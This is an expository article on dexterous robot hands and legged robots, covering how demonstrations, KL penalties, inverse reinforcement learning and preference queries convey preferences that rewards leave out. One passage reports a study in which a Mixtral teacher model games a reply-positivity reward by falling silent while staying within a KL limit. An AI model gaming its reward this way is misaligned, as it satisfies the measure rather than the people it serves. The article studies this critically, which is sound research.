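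Motions that earn about the same reward in training can perform differently once conditions change. In *Walk These Ways*, Margolis and Agrawal (2022) trained one policy for a four-legged robot on flat ground and let an operator choose how the robot moved, including its gait, its body height and how high it lifted its feet. For comparison, they trained a "gait-free" policy with the same method but without the reward terms for following those choices.

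They then tested both policies in simulation, first on flat ground and then among randomly placed platforms up to 16 cm high. A trotting robot moves diagonally opposite legs together, a pacing robot moves the legs on the same side together, a pronking robot jumps with all four legs at once, and a bounding robot alternates its front and back pairs.

| Gait | Share of maximum speed reward, flat ground | Power at 1 m/s, flat ground | Share of 10-second test survived, platforms |
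|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 0.95 | 24 W | 0.88 |
| Pace | 0.91 | 25 W | 0.87 |
| Pronk | 0.94 | 43 W | 0.82 |
| Bound | 0.88 | 39 W | 0.82 |
| Gait-free | 0.96 | 35 W | 0.83 |

On flat ground, every gait survived the full test. Trotting and the gait-free motion earned nearly the same speed reward, but trotting used about 30% less power and stayed up longer on the platforms. In a separate flat-ground test, the gait-free policy again had a small advantage, earning 0.94 of the speed reward to trotting's 0.92 and 0.76 of the turning reward to trotting's 0.70. Most of this advantage came from moving and turning fast at the same time. As with the vibrating robot, the unconstrained motion earned slightly more reward, but the motions differed much more on the preferences the reward left out.

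The gait-free policy also settled on one body height, because flat ground never required another. It could not get under a bar 22 cm above the floor. The adjustable policy crawled under the same bar when the operator lowered its body, although it had never been trained with obstacles.

Margolis and Agrawal also noticed that trotting and pronking were easier to learn and tended to dominate early in training, while pacing and bounding caught up later. This could explain why different seeds produce the same behaviour. If one motion is much easier to discover than the alternatives, most runs may settle on it before they find the others, even when the others would eventually earn as much reward.

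A robot hand trained with one of the methods in *DexTaG* picked up a marker pen with an unnatural grasp but failed to pick up a hammer. An awkward grasp may work for a light object but fail with a heavy one, though this result alone does not show that the grasp caused the failure.

### Robot hands that move the object equally well

In the closest test on hands, from November 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared their method, DexDuet, with policies from Mandi and colleagues' DexMachina. Both methods train two simulated hands to move an object as a person did in a recording. DexDuet also rewards each hand for touching the object where the person did, with the fingers in a similar arrangement.

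To separate contact quality from task success, Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of runs that tracked the object about equally well. Both runs in a pair used the same hand model and recording, and their tracking scores differed by at most 3 points out of 100. For moments when the person held part of the object firmly, the researchers checked whether the robot's hand was on the same part and measured how far its contact points slid over the next tenth of a second.

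Across 122 such pairs, both methods scored about 94 for tracking, but DexDuet preserved the person's contacts better in 117, with a median advantage of 17.9 points. Under the other policies, a hand often left the part that the person held, or its fingers slid.

Eleven raters watched 24 pairs of runs with similar tracking but clearly different contact scores, and judged in which run the robot handled the object more like the person did. They chose the run with the higher contact score in 251 of 264 judgments.

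These results show that hands can hold an object in many ways while moving it along the same path, but not that the good and bad contacts earned the same return. All the policies learned from demonstrations, and both methods rewarded copying the person's hands as well as moving the object. Zhang and colleagues matched the runs on tracking alone and did not score them under a common reward.

The contact terms also affected how well the hands did the task. With Inspire hands, DexDuet's average tracking score was 89.7. When Zhang and colleagues removed both new terms, it fell to 76.7, and six of the 21 runs failed. So rewarding good contacts did more than separate equally successful motions. Good contacts may have made the object easier to control, or the extra reward may have helped the search by guiding the hands to the right places to grip.

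### The comparison still missing for hands

None of these studies compares the returns of the best natural and best odd hand motions under the same original reward, which is the comparison needed to test the table's predictions. A researcher could make it using Wen and colleagues' method. They would first train policies from many seeds on the dense reward for a standard task, such as the ball or the hammer. They would then add a style reward from human hand recordings and train again with $\alpha$ at, say, 1, 0.99 and 0.95, recording force, joint travel and human likeness.

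The change in the policies' task return as their grasps became natural would show which prediction in that table fits. Training them further without the style reward would then show whether the natural grip lasted.

The computing time would be manageable. A typical DexDuet run takes about 22 hours on one graphics processor, so ten seeds at each of three values of $\alpha$ would take around 27 days on one processor, or under three days on ten.

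## Whether demonstrations state preferences or only guide the search

A designer who dislikes the way a robot hand moves can show it *demonstrations*, which are recordings of a person doing the task, either by remote control of the robot or with their own hands. Policies trained with demonstrations often move more like people, but researchers disagree about what the demonstrations contribute.

Demonstrations may convey preferences that the reward leaves out. A person who picks up a ball tucks the spare fingers away without thinking, and the recording contains every joint angle, so nobody has to write a formula for the habit. *One Demonstration, Many Objects* (2026) assumes that a demonstration specifies the desired motion of both the object and the hand, and Mandi and colleagues treat demonstrations partly as a goal specification.

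Alternatively, demonstrations may only guide the search. A recording puts the policy near a motion that works, and training on the reward can then refine that motion. *EaDex* (2026) uses demonstrations mainly to reduce the exploration needed. The EigenDEXplore results support this view, since human data affected only the noise during training and the hand still stopped using its odd pinch.

If demonstrations only guide the search, a designer can discard them once the hand has learned the task, but if they also define which motions are preferred, discarding them may let the odd motions return.

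### What demonstrations changed in the 2017 experiment

Rajeswaran and colleagues collected 25 successful demonstrations for each of their four tasks. For the ball, hammer and door, a person wearing a sensor glove and a virtual-reality headset controlled the simulated hand.

Training began with behaviour cloning, which adjusts the network to make the demonstrator's commands as probable as possible in the recorded situations. The cloned policies usually failed. In the hammer task, they often picked up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail. Small errors lead a cloned policy into situations that the recordings do not cover.

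Reinforcement learning then improved the cloned policy, using a policy gradient with an added imitation term:

$$g_{\text{aug}} = \sum_{\text{practice}} \hat{A}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;+\; w_k \sum_{\text{demonstrations}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The first sum is the usual one over the hand's own attempts. The second makes the demonstrated commands more likely, with a weight at iteration $k$ of

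$$w_k = 0.1 \times 0.95^k \times \max \hat{A}$$

where $\max \hat{A}$ is the largest advantage in the current batch of practice. The factor $0.95^k$ shrinks the imitation term as training goes on. Rajeswaran and colleagues reasoned that the demonstrated commands are at least as good as the policy's own at first, but that they should not bias the policy once it has caught up.

With demonstrations, the hand learned all four tasks from the sparse reward, including three on which it had learned nothing without them. The table compares the number of iterations it needed to reach 90% success with the number needed under the shaped reward without demonstrations. The last column gives $0.95^k$ at the point where the hand reached 90% success.

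| Task | With demonstrations | Without, shaped reward | Speed-up | Share of imitation weight left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 52 | 880 | 17 times | 7% |
| Hammer | 55 | 448 | 8 times | 6% |
| Door | 42 | 146 | 3.5 times | 12% |
| Pen | 30 | 864 | 29 times | 21% |

Rajeswaran and colleagues also reported that the motions looked more human, but they again relied on a video and did not score them. The ball policy trained with demonstrations tolerated changes to the ball's mass and size much better than the one trained without them. When the researchers also varied the ball during training, the shaped reward alone did not produce a robust policy in a comparable time, while training with demonstrations produced a policy even more robust than before.

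Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute the robustness to the human strategies in the recordings. If they are right, the robustness is a good example of an unstated preference, because a reward earned with one ball does not measure how well a grip would work on another. But the policy trained without demonstrations also learned from a shaped reward rather than a sparse one, so the shaping terms may have caused some of its odd motion and brittleness. It also practised 17 times as long with the same ball, which gave it more opportunity to adapt to that ball's exact size and weight.

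### A human style with little left to enforce it

By iteration 52, when the ball policy reached 90% success, the factor $0.95^k$ had fallen to about 7% of its starting value. The full weight on the imitation term also depends on the largest advantage, which varies from batch to batch, but it was clearly fading. The policy still moved the fingers in the human style. If some other way of moving them had earned much more sparse reward, the policy should have started to drift towards it.

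This is only a short test of whether the human style lasts. The factors $0.95^k$ sum to 20 over endless training, and the first 52 iterations account for about 18.6 of that. Ignoring changes in the largest advantage, the policy had therefore received 93% of all the imitation weight it could ever get, and it had hardly begun to train on the reward alone. By iteration 880, the length of the training without demonstrations, the factor would be about $10^{-20}$. If the human style lasted that long, it would be much better evidence that the reward does not favour an odd style.

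The pen task helps separate speed from style because its demonstrations did not come from a person. People found it hard to turn a pen between the fingers in virtual reality because the system gave no sense of touch. Rajeswaran and colleagues instead recorded a policy they had trained for many iterations by reinforcement learning on a well-shaped reward.

The pen recordings contained no human preferences. They reflected only the earlier reward and any habits the recorded policy had picked up by chance. Learning still sped up from 864 iterations to 30. The speedup is even larger when the reward is kept the same, since the hand took 2,900 iterations to learn the pen task from the sparse reward alone. It could learn no other task that way. Faster learning alone therefore does not show that a demonstration has passed on human preferences. If the recorded policy held the pen oddly, the new one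 probably learned to do so too.

### How a starting point chooses between equal policies

A demonstration can both guide the search and supply a preference. If the reward does not distinguish between two motions, a demonstration that gives the search a good starting point also determines which motion the hand learns.

Suppose a hand has three ways to pick up a ball. It can tuck its spare fingers in, raise one of them, or fumble and drop the ball. The first two earn a reward of 1 and the fumble earns 0. After imitating a person, the policy tucks its fingers in 80% of attempts, raises one in 10% and fumbles in 10%. In an idealized version of the natural policy gradient, with exact advantages and very small steps, the probability of choosing grasp $a$ after an amount of training $t$ is

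$$\pi_t(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{t\,r(a)}}{\sum_b \pi_0(b)\,e^{t\,r(b)}}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $r(a)$ is the reward for the grasp. By $t=5$, the fumble has fallen below 0.1%. The two successful grasps have gained equally, so the hand still tucks its fingers eight times as often as it raises one, and it will do so however long it trains. A policy that started with equal probabilities would end up choosing each successful grasp half the time.

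Imitation only provides a starting point here, and the reward has no term for fingers. Yet the result is the same as if the designer had asked for tucked fingers most of the time.

Now suppose that raising a finger earns a reward of 1.01 instead of 1. This small difference eventually outweighs the starting point. The ratio of tucked to raised grasps becomes $8e^{-0.01t}$. The hand still tucks its fingers about 75% of the time at $t=100$, but the two grasps are equally likely at about $t=208$, and by $t=500$ it tucks them only 5% of the time.

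To prevent this, the designer can keep paying for resemblance. One way is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as $\pi$ favours choices that $\pi_0$ makes rarely. If the penalty has weight $\tau$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\tau}$. With $\tau = 0.1$, the hand tucks its fingers about 88% of the time even though raising one gives slightly more reward, and further training does not change this.

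Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this kind of penalty for language models by treating the starting policy as a prior belief about good behaviour and the reward as evidence that updates it. When the reward doesn't favour one behaviour over another, the starting policy determines which is more likely.

The formulas for the penalized policy and the policy in training are identical if $t = 1/\tau$, so in this example, training on the plain reward for a time $t$ gives exactly the policy that would be best under a permanent penalty of weight $1/t$. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove a corresponding result for tasks with many steps, finitely many situations and actions, and continuous training. As training continues indefinitely, the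 policy approaches the optimal policy closest to its starting point, measured by a KL divergence averaged over the situations it visits. This fits the preference for random policies that Hu and colleagues proved, since a policy that starts with equal probabilities should stay as random as it can.

Guiding the search therefore differs from stating a preference only in whether the choice of motion survives further optimization. A starting point is like a preference whose weight falls as training continues. Its influence lasts indefinitely if the motions earn exactly the same reward, but fades if one earns even slightly more.

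Large neural networks show a similar tendency. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a network to reproduce given answers. In a small test, a network had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and could answer with any digit of the same kind. For a 4, it could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, so many policies were equally good. Reinforcement learning found solutions closer to the starting network than supervised fine-tuning on arbitrarily chosen correct answers did, and it preserved more of the network's earlier skill at recognizing clothing.

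They found the same pattern in language models and in a simulated robot arm that learned to pick up a can. The arm was rewarded only for success, with no penalty for moving away from its starting policy, and it largely kept its earlier ability to open and close drawers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes this retention to training on a policy's own attempts. Training on data that the initial policy generated once did not prevent forgetting, but regenerating the data at every pass through training greatly reduced it.

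None of these tests measured whether a hand kept a human style, and a policy can stay close to its starting point in KL divergence while moving one finger very differently. The tests still make it plausible that an initial imitation stage has lasting effects, and *Towards Affordance-Aware Robotic Dexterous Grasping with Human-like Priors* relies on such an effect. Its method first trains a policy with a reward for following human finger motion and a penalty for using power, then fine-tunes it to grasp objects.

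### A recipe that starts from human motion

Recent methods differ in how much human motion they keep in the reward. REGRIND, introduced in *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (Feng, Leung and colleagues, 2026), keeps very little. It takes one recording of a person using scissors or a screwdriver and computes a matching motion for a robot hand. It links points on the hand and the tool into a mesh, then chooses robot poses that distort the mesh as little as possible. This preserves the fingers' positions relative to the tool, even if the robot's fingers differ in length from the person's.

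Training uses this reference motion in two ways. Each practice attempt starts from a randomly chosen moment of the motion, so the hand can practise turning a screwdriver before it has learned to pick one up. The policy also outputs corrections to the reference instead of complete commands:

$$q_t^{\text{target}} = \bar{q}_t + \alpha \odot \pi_\theta(\bar{q}_t, o_t)$$

Here $\bar{q}_t$ is the reference pose, $o_t$ is what the robot senses, and $\alpha$ scales the correction for each joint. The reward mainly measures how closely the tool follows its recorded path. The tool's position has a weight of 1.5, the wrist's position has a weight of 0.05, and no term compares the robot's finger poses with the person's.

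The recipe constrains the fingers more than this list suggests. The reward penalizes corrections outside a set range and, for at least one of the two hands, large corrections in general. Since the corrections are measured from the human-derived reference motion, these penalties indirectly favor finger motion close to it. The reference also remains part of the controller after training, so the human motion is more than a starting point.

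Feng and colleagues compared their reference motions with those from a method modeled on DexMachina, which copies the human hand pose and then pushes the fingers out of any object they overlap. They trained policies on both sets of motions with the same reinforcement learning set-up. On the screwdriver tasks, the policies were about equally successful in simulation but not on the real robot.

| Robot hand | How the reference was made | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
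|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | preserves hand–tool relations | 99.7% | 10 of 10 |
| LEAP | copies the hand pose | 99.7% | 2 of 10 |
| WUJI | preserves hand–tool relations | 98.8% | 9 of 10 |
| WUJI | copies the hand pose | 99.3% | 5 of 10 |

On the WUJI hand, the pose-copying policy followed the tool's path slightly more closely in simulation, with an average error of 5.9 mm compared with 6.5 mm. On the real robots, the pose-copying policies had unstable grasps and made aggressive motions that overshot or hit the table. The reference motion therefore seems to have determined which of several policies with similar simulated performance was learned, and this affected reliability and safety.

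The reference also guided the search. On the scissors task with the LEAP hand, REGRIND succeeded in 99.8% of simulated attempts and the pose-copying version in 22.3%. A simpler conversion that ignored the object succeeded in at most 3.1% on each of the four combinations of hand and tool. Feng and colleagues do not report a test without the restarts or the corrections, so we can't tell from their results which of these contributed most. REGRIND also did not always transfer to real hardware, and it failed all ten real attempts with scissors on the WUJI hand.

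### What happens when the payment for resemblance stops

A method that keeps rewarding resemblance to a demonstration allows a more direct test, because experimenters can remove that reward and keep everything else the same. *DexLink* (Parakh, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test. Instead of a full recording, DexLink uses a few still poses of a human hand on an object, called templates. The designer chooses a template for each stage of the task, and the program converts the poses to the robot hand and links them into a rough reference motion. As in REGRIND, the policy learns corrections to this motion, and practice attempts start at points throughout it.

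DexLink also rewards resemblance throughout training. Following the object's planned path makes up 62.5% of the step-by-step reward's weight. A third goes to matching the shape of the template hand, its position relative to the object, and the robot's reference pose. The remaining 4% is for smooth joint motion, and completing the task earns a separate bonus.

One test task was to switch from gripping a mug on the top to gripping it on the side, then lift it. The change of grip is a preference that the mug's path does not capture. The table compares results for the full method and two reduced versions, averaged over three random seeds.

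| Result | Full method | Without resemblance rewards | Practice starts only at the beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug lifted | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mug held with the two grips in the right order | 92% | 0% | 33% |
| Notebook opened | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| Three blocks stacked | 87% | 0% | 30% |
| Banana passed to the other hand | 97% | 33% | 0% |

Without the resemblance rewards, the policy lifted the mug every time but never made the specified change of grip. It still had the reference motion, which included the change, and trained from starting states along that motion. These were therefore not enough to preserve the preference for changing grip.

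The remaining reward probably influenced the change. Changing grip doesn't help the lift, risks dropping the mug, and takes extra finger movement, which the smoothness term penalizes. This looks like the case in which raising a finger earns 1.01, where the starting point favours one motion but the reward slightly favours another, and training shifts the policy towards the second.

The other tasks show that the resemblance rewards also guided the search. Stacking three blocks requires no particular grip, yet the policy never managed it without these rewards. Restricting where practice started also hurt the results, even with the resemblance rewards in place. With only three seeds, the intermediate percentages are imprecise, and 33% may mean that one run succeeded and two failed.

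REGRIND produced human-like grasps without a reward for finger pose, while DexLink no longer changed its grip without such rewards. The tasks may explain part of the difference. A hand can operate scissors only if its fingers are in or around the handles, so the scissors' motion restricts the grip. A hand can lift a mug in many ways. Demonstrated preferences should therefore be easiest to lose in tasks that constrain the fingers least, where designers most need those preferences.

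Permanent rewards for resemblance can interfere with the task. When Parakh and colleagues tested DexLink on recordings with fast-moving objects, they turned off the template rewards because these can conflict with the object's required motion. A learned style reward is less rigid, but it can also conflict with the task.

### Many rewards explain the same demonstration

A designer might prefer to work out why the person moved that way and write the reasons into the reward. If the person tucked in a finger to protect it, a reward for protecting fingers could apply to a robot hand of a different shape. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer such a reward from behaviour.

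Different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe exactly how much about the reward a demonstrator's behaviour leaves undecided. They assume the best possible evidence, which is a complete policy instead of a few recordings, and they also assume a correct model of how the person turns preferences into actions.

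The reward behind a person's choices is ambiguous partly because adding potential-based shaping to it does not change which policies are best. It is also ambiguous because the choices depend on an action's average reward, not on how that reward is divided among the action's possible outcomes.

For example, suppose a person can squeeze a mug's handle or support the mug from below. When they squeeze, the pad of the index finger lands on the handle half the time and the side of the finger the other half. Reward A gives 1 in both cases. Reward B gives 2 for the pad and 0 for the side, so squeezing averages 1 under either reward. If supporting the mug from below gives 1.2 under both, the person will do that, and no amount of watching will show which reward they have.

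Now suppose a robot hand lands the pad on the handle 90% of the time. Squeezing is still worth 1 under reward A, but under reward B it is worth $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. Although the person's behaviour was consistent with both rewards, a robot with reward A should support the mug from below, while one with reward B should squeeze the handle.

Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity is harmless if the learner uses the inferred reward in the same environment, with the same discount factor, and the model of the person is correct. Every reward that fits the behaviour then leads to the same best policies. The guarantee no longer holds if actions have different effects in the new environment, even in a single situation. Two rewards that fit the same behaviour can then be 1 apart on their distance scale from 0 to 1. Changing the discount factor has the same effect in any environment where actions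 affect what happens next.

A robot hand differs from a human hand in friction, strength and finger length, so the same action has different effects in almost every situation. Demonstrations may therefore show how a person moves without showing what the robot should do when it cannot move that way. The theorems describe the worst case among all possible rewards, but demonstrations could narrow down the reward further if a designer knows that it depends on only a few things, such as force and contact. Recordings from several environments can also reduce the ambiguity.

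The model of the person adds another source of error. Most methods assume that people choose the best action or at least choose better actions more often. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that very small errors in such a model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, a person who controls a virtual hand without a sense of touch might squeeze harder than usual to be sure of the grip. A learner that assumes the person is acting optimally could wrongly infer that the person prefers more force.

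These problems matter less if the aim is only to reproduce the motion. Skalse and Abate point out that an inferred reward can be wrong about a person's reasons and still be useful for imitation. It becomes risky when the designer relies on the inferred reasons to decide how a different hand should move.

### Staying close to an imitator

The designer can also keep the KL penalty permanently, so that the policy improves only as far as it can while staying close to human behaviour. But the person's own policy isn't available, so the penalty has to measure closeness to a network that imitates the person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to such an imitator and still do things the person never would.

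Suppose a person never crushes a paper cup. A limited number of recordings cannot establish this, so an imitator trained on them might crush the cup in one attempt out of 1,000. It is still an excellent imitator, with a divergence from the person of only about 0.001. A policy that crushes the cup in every attempt has a divergence from the imitator of $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$. If the designer allows a total divergence of 10 per attempt, this policy is within the limit, even though its divergence from the person is infinite because the person never crushes the cup.

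KL divergence does not behave like ordinary distance. If two towns are each within a mile of a third, they are within two miles of each other, but KL divergence gives no such guarantee. Training makes the person's behaviour likely under the imitator, but behaviour the person would find unacceptable can still be likely too.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that more data helps surprisingly little for an idealized imitator. A careful predictor must allow for many possible behaviours, especially simple ones, in a situation unlike any in its data, because it has no evidence against them. A policy trained for reward can wait for such a situation and then switch to a simple behaviour that scores well. The divergence this requires depends on how simple the situation and the behaviour are to describe, and the bound on this divergence does not loosen merely because the imitator has seen more data.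 New situations become harder to describe as data accumulates, but extremely slowly.

They looked for this effect in Mixtral, a language model. It played a teacher, and its reward depended on how positive a simulated student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. When the total divergence allowed over a conversation was 20, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. Most of the divergence came early, when the teacher switched to silence. Further silence added little because it was by then predictable.

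Even with a limit of 10, training made the teacher partly silent. A divergence of 10 corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in real conversations repeatedly say nothing even that often. Another language model compared the transcripts and judged the original imitator better than the trained teacher in 85% of cases with the limit of 10 and 89% with the limit of 20.

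Nobody has run this experiment on a robot hand, but the conditions for the same failure are present. A policy that adds random noise to its commands gives some probability to every command within reach, including ones that no demonstrator gave. With 25 recordings, the imitator has to guess in many situations, such as when a ball has rolled against the wrist. Holding a joint against its stop is also a simple behaviour, and if it earned more reward, a limit on total divergence might not prevent it.

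Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps several models of the demonstrator that are still plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If one plausible model gives crushing the cup a probability of zero, so does the imitator, and no policy with a finite divergence from the imitator can crush the cup. Where the models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical way to compute this imitator faithfully, and a designer who used it would need someone available to show the hand what to do.

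## Which unstated preferences a human demonstration conveys

A policy can learn a preference from a demonstration only if the preference affected the person's movement and the recording captured the effect. A typical recording contains the angles of the finger joints, so it shows what human motion looks like. It usually doesn't include forces, and a human hand has no motors or gears to wear out. We should therefore expect demonstrations to convey plausibility fairly well, safety only in part, and wear hardly at all.

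### What people economize on when they move

Human arms and hands, like robot hands, have more joints than most tasks need. The review *Embodied sensorimotor control* points out that there are countless ways to reach for a cup of coffee, yet people make very similar movements. A common explanation is that people minimize effort, jerkiness or some other quantity. If so, recordings of their movements should contain traces of what they minimize.

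In *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* (2011), Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues studied which costs matter by having 20 people close their eyes and touch a tall vertical bar with a fingertip. Participants could touch it at any height, much as the ball reward lets the spare fingers move in any way. Most still kept to a preferred part of the bar, which depended on where the arm started.

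The researchers then searched for the weighted sum of eight candidate costs that best reproduced each person's arm paths. Most of the fitted cost came from mechanical energy and joint smoothness. The main measures of these were

$$E = \int \sum_j |\tau_j\,\dot\theta_j|\,dt \qquad\text{and}\qquad S = \int \sum_j \ddot\theta_j^{\,2}\,dt$$

where $\tau_j$ is the torque at joint $j$, $\dot\theta_j$ is the joint's speed and $\ddot\theta_j$ is its acceleration. On average, energy made up about 40% of the total cost and joint smoothness about 35%. Two people behaved unusually and touched the bar at very different heights from one trial to the next. For them, the best fit contained no energy term at all.

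These percentages describe a model that fits the movements, and another model might fit them nearly as well. In a later study of reaching, *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement*, the paths predicted by a composite cost function differed from the recorded paths by 5.5 cm on average. The error was 6.2 cm for a cost function based only on the geometry and timing of the movement, which was not significantly worse, and 15.5 cm for one based only on energy. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, because different reward functions can fit the same demonstrations.

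Accuracy also shapes human movement, because muscles become less precise as they work harder. Todorov and Jordan, in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, conclude from this that people should correct an error only if it interferes with the task, since any correction takes effort and may add new errors. Let $v^*(x)$ be the lowest expected cost of finishing the task from state $x$. If a disturbance $\delta x$ leaves this cost unchanged, so that $v^*(x+\delta x) = v^*(x)$, the best controller does not correct it.

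*Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002) describes a simulation in which two points start 20 cm apart and have to stop at the same place, wherever that is. Suppose the cost is the square of the distance between them at the end, in centimeters. The cost is zero if both points stop 1 cm too far to the right, but 4 if one stops 1 cm to the right and the other 1 cm to the left. In the simulation, the points always stopped close together, but the place varied considerably. The paper also reports experiments on people that support the theory.

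A single recording of a demonstration mixes details that the person controlled with details that just happened. Comparing many recordings can help a designer tell them apart, because the controlled details should vary less. A reward for following one recording exactly also rewards the accidental details, and Todorov and Jordan show that adding such terms generally worsens performance on the actual task.

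### Postures that look human

Finger joints move in strongly regular patterns, which makes plausible hand motions easier to learn from recordings. In 1998, Santello and colleagues asked people to shape their hands as if to grasp 57 different objects. *Analysis of hand synergies in healthy subjects during bimanual manipulation* reports that two combinations of joint movements explained more than 80% of the variance in 15 measured joints. *Neural bases of hand synergies* explains that the objects were imaginary so that the experimenters could study how people plan a grasp without a real object pushing the fingers into shape.

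Gupta and colleagues rely on the same kind of regularity when they draw exploration noise from human hand poses. A designer could also use it to measure how plausible a robot's pose is, by checking how far the pose lies from usual human poses. This check would catch a raised ring finger if people rarely raise it while carrying a ball, but it would not show whether anyone minds the raised finger.

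The usual combinations depend on what the hand is doing. According to *Postural Hand Synergies during Environmental Constraint Exploitation*, the less common combinations account for more of the variation when people press their hands against a surface while grasping. West and Hogan (2025) observe in *Kinematic hand synergies differ between reach and grasp and functional object manipulation* that much of the existing research covers simple grasping rather than tool use. A standard built from recordings of people picking things up could therefore class a normal way of using scissors as odd.

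### Which human costs carry over to motors

Of the qualities people seem to optimize for in their movements, smoothness probably carries over best to a robot. Qin and colleagues already keep jerk low, partly to limit wear.

Energy carries over less well, because the formula for $E$ includes work only while a joint is moving. A motor also draws current, and heats up, when it pushes without moving. Shaw, Agarwal and Pathak (2023), in *LEAP Hand*, hung a 2 kg weight from one of their robot's fingertips for an hour. The weight hardly moved, so the finger did almost no mechanical work, yet one motor drew up to 250 milliamps. In a simple electric motor, torque is proportional to current and heat to the square of current, so squeezing twice as hard produces four times the heat.

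People also tire when they hold a weight, but the strain is in different places than in a robot hand. The strongest muscles that bend the fingers are in the forearm, while the LEAP and Allegro hands have motors in the fingers. A grip that is comfortable for a person could therefore overheat a small motor at the base of one robot finger.

The reason people move gently may not apply to robots. People can gain accuracy by using less force because their muscles are less consistent under load. Robot hands have other sources of error, such as parts that bend and joints that overshoot, so copying a person's speed or grip may slow the robot without making it more accurate.

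### What a recording leaves out about safety

A recording shows where a person's hand went but not what the person was trying to avoid. Someone might carry a coffee cup 40 cm from a laptop on one trip and 15 cm from it on the next. Perhaps the distance didn't matter to them, or it did but they were busy keeping the cup upright. The recordings would look the same in either case, even though the robot should behave differently.

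Touch is even harder to infer from a demonstration. *Postural Hand Synergies during Environmental Constraint Exploitation* reports that the two main posture patterns stayed very similar when experimenters covered people's fingertips with rigid shells that reduced their sense of touch. Joint angles may therefore reveal little about what a person feels or how hard they press.

A person operating a robot remotely often can't feel the object. *DexSkin* (2025) describes a robot that learned to pick up blueberries from such demonstrations. It gripped the berries firmly and crushed them, probably because the operators had no sense of touch while recording. The researchers then let the robot practise with touch sensors and a reward that included force. It learned to correct its grip and did much less damage. The demonstrations here didn't convey the preference for an intact berry, so that had to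 come from a sensor and a reward term.

A designer who wants to write a force limit also has little guidance, because safety standards contain no pinch or crush limits specific to robot hands, according to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026).

### Finding the features that people neglected

One way to fill such gaps is to find out what the demonstrator neglected and ask about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe each path $\tau$ by a list of features, such as the distance to a laptop or how upright a cup stays. They model the probability that a person demonstrates the path as

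$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the value of feature $i$ along the path, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how consistently they attend to it. If $\beta_i$ is zero, the feature drops out of the formula whatever the value of $\theta_i$. More recordings made with the same inattention would not help.

The ASQ method measures how much each feature varies across demonstrations and compares this with the variation from simulated demonstrators who either attended to the feature or ignored it. If a feature varies widely, the person probably ignored it, which fits the theory that people control only what matters to them at the time. A language model removes features irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the remaining neglected features and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account.

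Twelve people gave demonstrations by guiding a real robot arm that carried a mug. The robot asked for new demonstrations in one of three ways: with no guidance, after showing its current behaviour, or after naming the neglected feature. The researchers scored the learned rewards by the quality of the paths that ranked highest under them, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst available paths. Naming the feature raised the score by 0.021 on average. New demonstrations lowered the score by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it first showed its behaviour.

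The improvement depended on how the program used the new demonstrations. After naming a feature, it gave them more weight as evidence about that feature and less as evidence about the others. When the researchers removed this weighting, the score fell by 0.017 even with the explanation. When they applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Information about what people were attending to apparently helped more than any improvement in how they moved. People also neglected the other features when the robot named one, so a new demonstration could supply missing information about one feature while leaving out information about another.

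### Asking questions instead of requesting more demonstrations

People who had trouble demonstrating a feature may have the same trouble again. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) therefore have the robot show two possible paths and ask which one the person prefers. Their program first sorts the features into three groups with the earlier detection method, then uses a different starting belief for each group about how much the person cares about those features.

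| Feature group | Initial estimate of its importance | Confidence in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | learned from the demonstrations | as strong as the demonstrations justify |
| Underspecified | zero | none, so any value remains possible |
| Irrelevant | zero | high if the language model is sure |

For the last group, the program queries a language model ten times on whether the feature matters, and its confidence rises with the number of "no" answers.

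The program then picks the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. Since nearly all the uncertainty concerns the underspecified features, it tends to pick paths that differ in those features. It can also show the person which feature to focus on.

Suppose the robot considers it equally likely that a person is indifferent to the laptop (weight 0) or wants the cup kept away from it (weight 3). It shows the person two paths that are identical except that one stays a unit further from the laptop. An indifferent person picks the more distant path half the time, while one who wants the cup kept away picks it with probability $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or about 95%. If the person picks the more distant path in each of four such choices, the odds that they care are about 13 to 1. The original demonstrations could not have distinguished these two possibilities if the person had ignored the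 laptop while making them.

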